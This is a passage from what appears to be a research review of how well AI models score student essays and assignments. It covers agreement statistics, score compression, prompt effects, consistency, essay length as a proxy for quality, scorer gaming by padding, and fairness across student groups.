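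Agreement was usually higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and it tended to be higher when the prompt included a detailed rubric and example essays. It was also higher on public datasets such as ASAP than on ordinary classroom work. The reviewers offer these only as impressions. They had planned to record how each study wrote its prompts and whether it fine-tuned the model, but too many studies didn't report this.

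They also declined to calculate an average. They had QWKs for 38 studies, correlations for 22 and other statistics for five, which can't sensibly be averaged together. Some studies published only their best result, while others gave an average or a full range. Only three studies clearly involved primary-school pupils, and 53 used essays in English.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) avoids some of these problems by analysing 890 QWKs, all for the same ten short-answer questions from the second phase of the ASAP competition. The QWKs come from many models and training methods. Hardy's statistical model estimates how each feature of a scorer or question affects agreement, while allowing for differences between studies.

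The type of model had the largest effect. GPT-style models, which are trained to predict the next word, agreed less well with human raters than encoder models such as BERT, which process a whole answer at once. Hardy puts the gap at 0.37 on a transformed scale that stretches out high QWKs. On the original QWK scale, a GPT-style model would reach about 0.52 where a comparable encoder model reaches 0.75, a gap of 0.23. Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of such estimates.

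Agreement was also lower on reading questions than on science questions. On the same conversion, a scorer with a QWK of 0.75 on a science question would have a QWK of about 0.64 on a reading question. Larger models had slightly higher agreement.

Hardy found no sign that AI scorers do better on questions where human raters agree with each other more. This is surprising, because errors in the human scores limit how high a QWK can go. But with only ten questions, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

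Hardy also notes that nearly all the other published studies of these ten questions either didn't report QWK or left some of the questions out, and concludes that researchers are hiding poor results. The omissions suggest that the published figures are too favourable, but they don't prove that researchers meant to hide anything.

### Newer models on school essays

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tested 18 open-weight models, which a school can download and run itself, on 1,000 essays, and four of Anthropic's Claude models on the first 50. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of writing by American students in grades 6 to 10, scored from 1 to 6. Each model got the official rubric and one essay at a time, with no scored examples.

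| AI scorer | QWK on 1,000 essays | QWK on the first 50 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.85) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 0.73 (0.61 to 0.81) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.75) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 0.51 (0.28 to 0.68) |
| GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model) | 0.60 | 0.59 (0.38 to 0.75) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.58 | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.71) |
| gpt-oss-20b (worst open-weight model) | 0.27 | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.49) |

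Two human raters agree with each other at a QWK of 0.745 on the full dataset. Given only a rubric, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came close to this, but none of the open-weight models did. The intervals are too wide to tell which of the two Claude models is better. Rangel and Davalos point out that these intervals also overlap with those of the best open-weight models. But all the models scored the same 50 essays, so testing the differences between them directly would be more informative than checking for overlap.

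Fifty essays are also too few to show how the Claude models score the best ones. Only 7% of the 1,000 essays had a human score of 5 or 6, so a batch of 50 would contain about four.

Among the open-weight models, size and price poorly predicted agreement with human raters. GLM-5.2 has 24 times as many parameters as Google's Gemma-4-31B and costs six times as much to run, but the difference in their QWKs was within the margin of error. Newer versions weren't reliably better either. GLM-5.3's QWK was 0.50, well below GLM-5.2's. A school that has tested one version therefore can't assume the next will do at least as well.

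Adjacent agreement again made weak scorers look strong. The open-weight models had 82% to 95% adjacent agreement but only 36% to 49% exact agreement.

### University assignments

OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge, tested AI scorers on 761 psychology assignments that students at three British universities had submitted for their degrees. Academics had already marked the assignments out of 100. In March 2026 the researchers scored them with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

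The team tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the assignments, then used each model's best prompt to score the other 608. These figures come from those 608, so they are more trustworthy than results from the assignments used to choose the prompts.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| QWK, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.378 | 0.318 |
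| QWK, GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.282 |
| QWK, weighted average of the three | 0.607 | 0.420 | 0.344 |
| Same degree class as the human mark (weighted average) | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Typical gap from the human mark (weighted average) | 5.2 points | 5.2 points | 8.3 points |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so researchers who tested it only at Cambridge might have recommended it to everyone.

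The typical gap between AI and human marks was the same at Cambridge and Nottingham, but QWK was much lower at Nottingham, where the marks were less spread out. The AI marks were further from the human ones at Manchester Metropolitan, which had more very high and very low marks. AI scorers handle such marks badly, but this explained only 0.4 points of the 3.1-point difference from Cambridge. Even among assignments with human marks in the 60s, the typical gap was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

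GPT-5.4's rank correlation with human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, while the best figure at the other two universities was below 0.50. The difference could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the marking itself. Corsi and colleagues couldn't measure how well the academics at each university agreed with one another, because each assignment had only one final human mark. Earlier studies of psychology marking found correlations between markers from 0.47 to 0.93, a range that includes the Cambridge figure.

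The project's report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, concludes that none of the three models is yet "good enough" and that each university should test AI scorers on its own assignments. The variation between universities strongly supports testing at each one. The assignments came from 125 volunteers, so results for a full year group could differ.

A second British study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), tested older models on fewer essays. The researchers, from Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne, had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, then combined the marks using the original assignment's weights.

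The academics' average mark was 66.1. When ChatGPT-4o had only the rubric and the essay, its average was 1.2 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 Instant's average was 3.6 points lower. When the researchers entered all the essays one after another in a single chat, both models' averages were about 7 points above the academics'. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat could therefore raise everyone's marks by accident.

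The differences between ChatGPT's marks and the human marks were much larger for individual students than on average. Across all the set-ups, ChatGPT's overall mark for an essay ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 points above it. On single criteria, the differences ranged from −37 to +40.

### Score compression

The main reason for this contrast is score compression: AI scorers mark weak essays too high and strong essays too low. These errors largely cancel out, so the average barely changes. In the OpRaise study, the average difference between AI and human marks depended heavily on the human mark.

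| Human mark | Average AI mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above (First class) | −11.9 |

A straight line describes the pattern fairly well. For the weighted average of the three models, the published averages and slope give roughly:

predicted AI mark = 60.9 + 0.27 × (human mark − 63.5)

The AI gives 60.9 to an assignment with an average human mark of 63.5, so its marks are only 2.6 points too low overall. But it marks strong work too low and weak work too high, which can shrink a 30-point gap between two assignments to about eight. An assignment with a human mark of 75 gets about 64 and drops from a First to an upper second, while one with a human mark of 45 gets about 56 and rises from a Third to a lower second.

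Every model in the study gave a narrower range of marks than human markers did at every university. The standard deviation of the AI marks was between 46% and 83% of that of the human marks. Deborah Talmi, who leads OpRaise, warned in an announcement by the University of Cambridge (2026) that relying heavily on current models would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance".

The school essays show the same pattern. For the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested, 97% of scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of human scores. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6, and an average of 2.15 to essays that human raters scored 1. The typical model's recall was 3% for essays scored 5 or 6 and 8% for essays scored 1. Kimi-K2.6's average score was only 0.01 points below the human average, but its QWK was 0.49.

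Kay and colleagues found the strongest compression. Their statistical model predicts that ChatGPT would give about 66 to an essay that a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one marked at 80, so a 30-point difference shrinks to about one point. They conclude that language models may "broadly recognise better and weaker essays", which seems too favourable given these figures.

Some of this apparent compression comes from errors in the human marks. An essay with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a lenient marker, so a perfectly accurate AI scorer would tend to give it a lower mark. If the reliability of the human marks is 0.70, a 10-point difference between two essays' marks reflects a 7-point difference in their true scores on average, and a perfect scorer would have a slope of 0.70 in the formula above. If reliability is 0.47, the lowest correlation from the earlier studies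 of psychology marking, the slope would be 0.47. The actual slope was 0.27, so human error can't explain all of the compression.

Regression to the mean probably explains more of the compression in the bioscience study. Kay and colleagues deliberately chose essays with a wide range of marks, and each mark came from a single academic. A second academic, like ChatGPT, would probably have given less extreme marks to the essays at either end. Comparing the second academic's marks with ChatGPT's would show how much of the compression comes from ChatGPT.

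### Attempts to correct compression

The OpRaise team told the models not to bunch their marks in the middle. This improved none of them and made Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less accurate. Giving the models the usual distribution of grades cut the typical error of Claude and Gemini by about half a point, but it didn't help GPT-5.4.

They also tried correcting the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 points to every Claude mark raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and reduced its typical error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK again, to 0.49, but increased the typical error to 7.6 points. For example, if Claude wrongly places an essay above the average, stretching moves it further up. A university that looked only at QWK would think stretching had improved the marks, although they would typically be further from the human marks than after adding 3.9 points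 alone.

Averaging several models' scores, another common suggestion, didn't reliably beat the best single model at any of the three universities. On 63% of assignments, all three models scored above the human mark or all three scored below it, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias, so using one to check another may give false reassurance.

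The shared compression supports this, but the 63% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If the only human mark for an assignment is too low, three accurate AI scorers will all score the assignment higher and appear to share an error. A second human mark for each assignment would help distinguish the models' errors from the human markers' errors.

### The effect of prompts and human help

Small changes to an AI scorer's instructions can matter a great deal. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested 171 combinations of model and prompt on a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students, each graded by two people. The best combination had a typical error of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders typically differed by 2.61. If the AI scorer's target was the average of the two graders, a third human grader would be expected to miss it by about 2.3 points. The best AI scorer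 was therefore probably more accurate than one human, although choosing the best of 171 results somewhat overstates its accuracy.

Then the researchers added a short introduction telling the model to be a strict grader. The typical error rose to at least 8 points for 14 of the 17 open-weight models, and three stopped grading altogether. The researchers traced these problems to two sentences about withholding credit, one of which was "never give partial credit". A teacher could easily write that sentence without expecting it to disrupt the scoring.

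The effect of a rubric also varies. In the OpRaise study, the university's full rubric increased Gemini 3 Flash's typical error by 1.3 points and made almost no difference to the other two models. But *SoK* (2026), a review of AI grading of legal answers, finds that a task-specific rubric improves agreement more than anything else. These results are compatible because a university's general criteria describe the qualities of good work in any assignment, while a task-specific rubric can list the points a good answer to the question should make.

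*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a paper presented at the American Educational Research Association's April 2026 meeting, reports the largest drop in agreement. The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to score middle and high school students' evaluations of scientific evidence. They gave it a rubric and example answers, checked its scores for consistency and worked through three batches with it interactively. Kappa was between 0.73 and 0.75. When they took the context out of the prompt and stopped overseeing the scoring, kappa fell to −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

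This shows that a good result may not hold when people use the system differently. However, the researchers removed the context and the oversight together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The higher figures describe GPT-4o working with people, so a school that plans to let a model score without supervision needs to test it that way.

### Does an essay get the same score twice?

An AI model that scores the same work again usually gives it the same mark, or nearly the same. Corsi and colleagues rescored 165 assignments five times with each of three models, using the setting that makes a model's output least random. The intraclass correlation between runs, where 1 means identical marks, was at least 0.97 for all three. OpRaise reports a similar check over five days in which 99% of Gemini's marks, 98% of Claude's and 84% of GPT-5.4's were identical.

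Consistency was lower on the ordinary ChatGPT website, which is what most teachers would use. Kay and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.1 Instant each mark 15 essays five times, in a new chat each time. The intraclass correlation for the overall mark was 0.97 for ChatGPT-4o but 0.82 for GPT-5.1 Instant. For credibility, one of the seven criteria, GPT-5.1 Instant's correlation was only 0.50. Overall marks were more consistent because random differences between the criteria partly cancelled out.

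High consistency is reassuring for students, but it doesn't make the marks accurate. It also means that averaging repeated runs of the same prompt will do little to fix errors like compression, which recur in each one.

These checks cover a few days at most, and companies often update their models. According to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), Pack and colleagues found in 2024 that correlations between AI and human scores declined between two dates. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Claude 2, all now superseded. But a school using any commercial model faces the same risk unless it can keep using the same version.

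### Fine-tuned and prompted scorers

Models trained on human-scored answers have generally agreed better with human raters than models given only a prompt have. Rangel and Davalos cite QWKs of 0.78 to 0.80 on ASAP 2.0 for models that Ormerod and Kehat fine-tuned in 2025. Claude Fable 5.1's QWK of 0.75 is slightly lower, but its interval includes 0.80. If the official scores are averages of two raters, a scorer as accurate as one human would get about 0.80, which is roughly what the fine-tuned models get.

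The gap has been wider on short answers. Hardy reports that the best results from prompting GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 on the ten ASAP questions were far worse than the 2012 baseline. The best fine-tuned systems did much better, but they combine several models, each trained to score a single question. Hardy's results don't cover the models released in late 2026, which may have closed much of the gap, as Fable 5.1 appears to have done on essays.

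Fine-tuning no longer needs a large project. Rangel and Davalos cite a version of Google's Gemma-3-27B that reached a QWK of 0.70 on essays from an English-language test after training on 480 of them. In the computer-vision study, researchers used about 3,900 graded answers from two exams to train a small add-on for each of five small open-weight models. All five agreed with the pair of human graders at least as well as a single human grader did. Strict instructions, which had made other models score much less accurately, changed these models' typical error by no more than 0.32 points.

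A cheaper option is to leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores using a few human-scored essays. Rangel and Davalos averaged the scores of their three best open-weight models, then used 100 human-scored essays to set new cut-offs between the six score levels. This gave a QWK of only 0.62. Adding essay length to the calculation raised QWK to 0.76, and the share of essays with a human score of 5 or 6 that got the correct score rose from 49% to 71%. Even with 25 scored essays, QWK was 0.72.

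The paper concludes that calibration, not model capacity, limits prompted scoring, but its results don't really support this. New cut-offs alone helped very little, and most of the gain came from adding length, which is a problematic measure of writing. Claude Fable 5.1 also got 0.75 on its 50 essays without any calibration, which suggests that a more capable model helps.

The adjustment mostly carried over to new essay questions. When the researchers set it using six questions and tested it on a seventh, the average QWK was 0.74. The exception was a question about car-free cities, which had the longest essays. The adjusted scores had a QWK of 0.63 on that question, while the best single open-weight model reached 0.70 without adjustment.

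## Does agreement show that the AI scores the right qualities and treats student groups fairly?

When Rangel and Davalos calibrated language models' scores, most of the gain came from essay length. A program that only counted words, calibrated on 100 human-scored essays, reached a QWK of 0.69, higher than any of the 18 open-weight models. Such a program cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, so a QWK of 0.69 on these essays does not show that a scorer can.

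### Length as a stand-in for quality

Students who write well usually write more, partly because developing an argument takes words. In the same ASAP 2.0 essays, the average human score rose from 1.88 for the shortest fifth to 4.07 for the longest. A scorer can therefore put essays in roughly the right order by measuring length or another feature that tends to accompany good writing, such as rare vocabulary.

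Madnani and Cahill (2018), in *Automated Scoring*, argue that length is not part of writing proficiency, so developers should not use it as a feature, however closely it tracks the scores. They also warn against dropping a feature that measures an important part of writing just because removing it barely changes agreement.

Agreement cannot reveal that an AI is scoring a stand-in for quality, such as length, if the two rise and fall together in the test sample. Suppose a scorer gives one point for every 100 words, and its developer tests it on essays by students who don't know this. A 300-word essay that deserves a 3 gets a 3, and agreement looks good. Once students learn the rule, they can pad the same essay to 500 words and get a 5. The published QWK stays the same, because nobody in the test sample padded an essay. Students who don't pad are then at a disadvantage, and teachers have a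 reason to teach padding.

Current language models seem to depend on essay length less than human raters do. Rangel and Davalos found a rank correlation of 0.73 between length and human scores, and 0.42 between length and the typical model's scores. That model scored the shortest fifth of essays about half a point higher than human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Compression explains part of these gaps, since long essays tend to have high human scores. But compression alone would leave the order of the essays roughly unchanged, and so would have little effect on the rank correlation.

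Other studies of language models report similar results. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between essay length and human scores on ASAP 2.0, and attributed the models' bias mainly to how strictly they score, not to relying too much on length. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested models small enough to run on a home computer. A program that used only essay length reached a QWK of 0.52, higher than any of those models.

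Adding essay length to a language model's scores makes them match the raters' scores more closely, but may make them a worse measure of writing. Rangel and Davalos acknowledge that models that give length less weight may follow the rubric more closely. They advise against using length to score essays when the results matter, and suggest publishing the QWK of a program that scores by length alone next to the AI scorer's.

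A developer can also check whether the AI scorer rewards length more than the raters do by subtracting the human score from the AI score for each answer and testing whether the difference grows with length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial, demonstrates this on simulated scores with a built-in length bias. For every extra 9.5 words (one standard deviation), the AI score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score. None of its earlier checks of agreement and consistency had detected the bias. Because the test uses the raters as the standard, it can't show whether the raters themselves give length too much weight.

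### The dispute over Shermis and Hamner's claim

The best-known argument about agreement began in April 2012, when Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, presented results from the trial of commercial scoring systems that accompanied the ASAP competition. Nine vendors trained their systems on 60% of about 22,000 student essays from six American states. Shermis and Hamner compared the systems on 4,343 essays held back for testing, divided among eight sets. They concluded that automated systems could produce scores similar to human ones. The university claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release, and newspapers repeated the claim.

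Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented his objections in March 2013, and they appear in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (Perelman, 2024). His main objection to the study's method is that it compared the human raters with each other but the machines with the official "resolved" score. In four of the eight sets, which held 55% of the essays, the official score was the higher of the two human scores. A machine trained on official scores could learn to round up, while the human raters did not know that rounding up would count in their favour. The human raters' average scores in these sets were 0.12 to 0.18 points below the official average.

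The next table gives the QWKs that Perelman reproduces from the study. The last column applies Uto's formula for a scorer as accurate as one human rater. Set 2 has two rows because raters gave the library essays one score for writing and another for language conventions.

| Essay set | Official score | Two human raters | Median of nine machines | As accurate as one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two scores | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
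| 2, writing | First rater's score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2, conventions | First rater's score | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 3 | Higher of two scores | 0.77 | 0.72 | – |
| 4 | Higher of two scores | 0.85 | 0.76 | – |
| 5 | Higher of two scores | 0.74 | 0.81 | – |
| 6 | Higher of two scores | 0.74 | 0.76 | – |
| 7 | Sum of two scores | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 8 | Sum of two scores | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

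Only the library essays allow a direct comparison, because the second human rater and the machines were all measured against the first rater. The second rater agreed with the first clearly better than the machines did. For writing, the second rater's QWK was 0.80, while the nine machines' QWKs ranged from 0.62 to 0.74.

On sets 1, 7 and 8, the median machine is about as accurate as one human rater after correction with Uto's formula. Without the correction, the machines appear more accurate than the humans, but only because the sum of two scores is easier to match than one rater's score. Perelman is therefore right that the study's comparison favoured the machines, but the study's conclusion that the scores were similar holds up on these three sets.

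Some of his own comparisons favour the humans. On the first essay set, the raters had to agree on a scale of 1 to 6, while the machines had to match a sum from 2 to 12, which made exact matches harder. He points out that the raters matched each other exactly on 64% of essays, while the best machine matched the official score on only 47%.

Perelman also objected to what the scores measured. Five of the eight sets contained answers averaging 99 to 173 words, closer to paragraphs than essays, and none of the eight kept its paragraph breaks. Raters scored four of the sets on understanding of a text, not on writing. For a question about docking airships at the Empire State Building, the scoring notes listed the obstacles a student could mention. Perelman thought he could write a program to score these answers well by counting key words. High agreement on such a question is very weak evidence that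 a machine can judge an argument.

Essay length accounts for only part of the agreement between current language models and human raters. In Rangel and Davalos's results, the typical model's correlation with human scores fell from 0.53 to 0.36 after they allowed for length, so about two-thirds of it remained. Perelman also argued, in an earlier chapter, that automated scorers match human grades almost entirely because of length, but that claim is too strong for current language models.

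Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in 2013 that the criticisms mostly didn't make sense, and that he and Hamner were at least doing research while their critics did little. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis on the data, because the vendors had agreed to take part only if he didn't, but said that other researchers could run one. Perelman objected that the original paper had not disclosed this condition. He added that, without significance tests, some of the machines' best results among 405 comparisons could be luck.

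Randy Bennett of ETS and his colleague Mo Zhang reanalysed the results in 2016. According to AEU NT's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a teachers' union document opposing machine scoring of Australia's national tests, their analysis refutes the claim that the machines were as reliable as human readers. By 2013, Smarter Balanced, one of the two groups of states planning new tests, had already dropped its plan to have machines score all the writing and assigned 40% of it to humans.

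### Nonsense, padding and off-topic answers

Changing an answer and scoring it again shows more directly what affects the score. Perelman did an extreme version of this with BABEL, a program that generates grammatical nonsense. In 2014 Education Week published a BABEL essay containing the sentence "Fair is the most fundamental postulate of humankind." An automated scorer gave the essay 5.4 out of 6, which put it in the 90th percentile. Perelman later used BABEL to test ETS's e-rater in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020).

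Researchers responded with software that detects BABEL essays. A National Education Policy Center commentary complains that this catches the people who point out the flaw without fixing the flaw itself. The complaint is fair, because students are unlikely to hand in pure nonsense. They are more likely to add impressive words to an ordinary essay, and software that recognises BABEL's output may not detect this.

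Newer scorers can be much harder to fool. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a system in which GPT-5 models check an answer for specific features and a regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 short answers to questions about handling workplace and study situations, then scored them again.

| Change to the answers | Average score |
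|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Sentences added restating the question's scenario | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase added about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average score. Repeating the whole answer lowered it. By contrast, Ravindran and Choi (2025) found that the same trick raised scores from another kind of language-model scorer by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale.

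The stock phrase raised the average score by 0.17 points. The spread of scores also narrowed, which suggests that the phrase helped weak answers more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tried only one phrase, but a student could memorise several. A student could also prepare a good answer about a skill such as collaboration and reuse it for any question on that skill. Answers reused this way still averaged 2.38, and only 13% got the minimum score.

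Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they did not ask human raters to score the altered answers. The results also come from a test on which spelling and style are not supposed to count. A scorer for an English exam would need different checks, because a badly misspelled answer should lose marks on that kind of exam.

### Comparing reasons for scores

Language models can explain their scores, so developers can also compare their explanations with those of human raters. Hua and colleagues did this for the 30 emails by learners of Chinese. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the model's explanation was to the first rater's, with 1 as the maximum.

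Explanations were no more alike when the scores matched than when they differed by a point. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average similarity was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they were one point apart. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 0.60 and 0.61, and for GPT-3.5 they were 0.46 and 0.54. If agreement came from noticing the same strengths and weaknesses, we would expect explanations to be more alike when the scores matched.

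This is weak evidence, however. All the models are now old, and with only 30 emails, some of the comparisons include just a handful. The researchers also deleted common function words before measuring similarity, using a standard list that includes "not", so "the email did not answer the question" and "the email did answer the question" would have looked the same. The measure probably reflects the topics in an explanation more than the judgments about them.

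Even a convincing explanation may not describe how the model arrived at the score, because the explanation is also text that the model generates. If the stated reason for a lost point is weak evidence, a developer can test this by strengthening the evidence and scoring the essay again.

### Comparing groups of students

An AI scorer that uses a stand-in for quality may also be unfair to some groups of students, since groups can differ in how they write. Test developers should collect evidence that scores are valid for each relevant subgroup, according to the American testing profession's 2014 standards, which Madnani and Cahill quote.

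The simplest check is the group SMD:

group SMD = (AI average for the group − human average for the group) / standard deviation of human scores

Using the whole sample's standard deviation keeps the unit the same for every group. If the SMD were −0.20 for girls and 0.05 for boys, switching to the AI scorer would lower girls' results relative to boys' by a quarter of a standard deviation.

A group's standardized mean difference (SMD) shows how its results would change under AI scoring, but not why. Suppose an AI scorer moves every score 30% of the way towards the overall average, whoever wrote the essay. A group that averages half a point below the overall average would gain 0.15 points, and a group half a point above it would lose 0.15. This helps one group and harms the other, even though the scorer has no bias related to group membership.

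A scorer can also be unfair to a group whose SMD is zero. Suppose it gives English learners an average of 0.2 points too many on 60 weak answers, 0.5 points too few on 24 strong ones, and the right score on the others. The errors add up to 12 points in each direction, so the group SMD is zero even though learners who wrote strong answers are scored too low on average.

A developer can find such problems by comparing AI scores for students from different groups whose answers got the same human score. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) describes this "conditional score difference" and several alternatives. One of them, overall score accuracy, measures how much of the variation in the AI scorer's squared errors is related to group membership. Another, equalised odds, requires that students in every group have the same chance of getting a given score, both among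 those who deserve it and among those who don't. In the study, both trained scorers and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had problems with bias.

Rater error complicates comparisons at the same human score. Suppose human scores have a reliability of 0.70 in two groups, one averaging 3.4 and the other 2.8. A human score of 4 is more likely to be a lucky one in the lower-scoring group. The average true score of students who got a 4 is:

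higher-scoring group: 3.4 + 0.70 × (4 − 3.4) = 3.82

lower-scoring group: 2.8 + 0.70 × (4 − 2.8) = 3.64

A perfectly accurate AI scorer would therefore look biased, because it would score students in the second group 0.18 points lower than students in the first group with the same human score. Matching students on the average of two human scores would reduce this false difference to about 0.11 points. Developers need to allow for this false difference before they conclude that a small gap is unfair.

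### Why a lower kappa for one group can mislead

Many studies instead calculate QWK separately for each group and compare the results. This can mislead because QWK depends on how spread out the scores are, as well as on the size of the errors. For example, two groups might both have a mean squared difference of 0.40 between AI and human scores, with matching AI and human averages within each group. If the AI and human scores each have a variance of 1 in the first group, its QWK is 1 − 0.40 / (1 + 1) = 0.80. If they each have a variance of 0.5 in the second group, its QWK is 1 − 0.40 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.60.

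This matters for one of the main studies of English learners, *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?*, by Tamara Tate's team. It used GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, to score American secondary students' essays on a scale of 1 to 6. The group SMDs below come from the published averages and standard deviations.

| | History: English learners | History: others | English: English learners | English: others |
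|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 65 | 428 | 84 | 865 |
| Human average | 2.47 | 3.27 | 2.82 | 3.43 |
| AI average | 2.62 | 3.56 | 2.90 | 3.40 |
| Group SMD | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Standard deviation of human scores | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| AI–human weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Exact agreement | 18% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Agreement within one point | 75% | 77% | 92% | 89% |

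Weighted kappa was lower for English learners in both subjects, but their scores were also less spread out, so the lower kappa doesn't by itself show that the AI scored their essays less accurately. For the English essays, the identity implies a mean squared difference of about 0.90 for learners and 1.12 for other students. These estimates are rough because the study's kappa penalises large errors slightly less steeply than QWK does. They suggest that the AI made smaller errors on learners' essays, which fits the higher exact and adjacent agreement.

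For the history essays, the estimated spread of scores is 1.35 for learners and 1.58 for the others, but here exact and adjacent agreement were slightly lower for learners. Two human raters also scored these essays, and their weighted kappa was 0.81 for learners and 0.82 for the others, so the narrower spread did not lower the humans' kappa. By the same rough calculation, squared disagreements on learners' essays were about 30% smaller between human raters but only about 15% smaller between AI and human. The AI therefore fell further short of the agreement between human raters on learners' essays, even if its errors were no larger in points.

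With so few learners, chance could also explain the gaps in kappa, since neither gap is much bigger than its standard error. In March 2024, the researchers tested GPT-4 on all the essays together. Kappa was higher than with GPT-3.5, rising from 0.52 to 0.58 for other students but only from 0.36 to 0.37 for learners. A new model may therefore improve average agreement while improving it little for some groups.

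Tate's team concludes that there is "no clear harm to English learners", partly because a regression found no significant link between AI scoring and these students' results. The regression compared average scores, and opposite effects in history and English largely cancelled out. AI scoring widened the gap between English learners and other students from 0.80 to 0.94 points in history and narrowed it from 0.61 to 0.50 in English. A school would need to check the effect in its own subject before relying on the overall result.

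### GPT-4o and newer systems

A larger test of a chatbot across student groups also used a superseded model, GPT-4o. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had it score about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that were not public, so it was unlikely to have been trained on them. GPT-4o gave no essay a 6, even though the prompt included an example essay for each score and the share of essays that normally receive it.

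GPT-4o's average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students was 0.71 standard deviations above its average for Black students. The gap was 0.34 between English learners and other students, 0.38 between economically disadvantaged students and their peers, and 0.08 between girls and boys. The human scores followed similar patterns, so these gaps don't show that GPT-4o was biased. Within each group, GPT-4o's average differed from the human average by a small or negligible amount.

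This is reassuring about averages, but Burleigh and colleagues point out that a scorer that rarely gives high scores can deny them to strong students in a historically low-scoring group without changing the group's average much. They suggest comparing Black and Asian students whose work is of equal quality.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) found this kind of problem in scorers trained on answers to California's science test. The training data contained few high-scoring answers by English learners, so the scorers learned mostly from the way other students write. They then scored English learners too low when those students knew the science but expressed it differently. Adding artificial high-scoring answers by English learners to the training data reduced the bias about as much as adding real ones, without reducing overall accuracy.

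A prompted model avoids this cause because nobody trains it on the test's scored answers, but there is little evidence on the newest models. Rangel and Davalos report no results by student group for their 22 models, although ASAP 2.0 records students' race, gender, language status and economic disadvantage. Even if they had, their sample would include too few essays with a human score of 5 or 6 to show whether strong English learners get the scores they deserve. If about 9% of the writers were English learners, as in the English essays that Tate's team used, 1,000 essays would include at most about six high-scoring learners. The 50 essays that the Claude models scored might include none.

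*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* describes a larger test, with data that include 1,100 English-test essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. It checks whether any effect of first language is the same at different proficiency levels. The paper notes that few studies of language-model scorers have looked at first language.

Removing names and other personal details from essays doesn't guarantee fair treatment. According to *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), language models can detect students' backgrounds from the way they write. The study therefore varies writing style, without giving the model demographic labels, and tests whether the scores change.

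### When the human scores are biased

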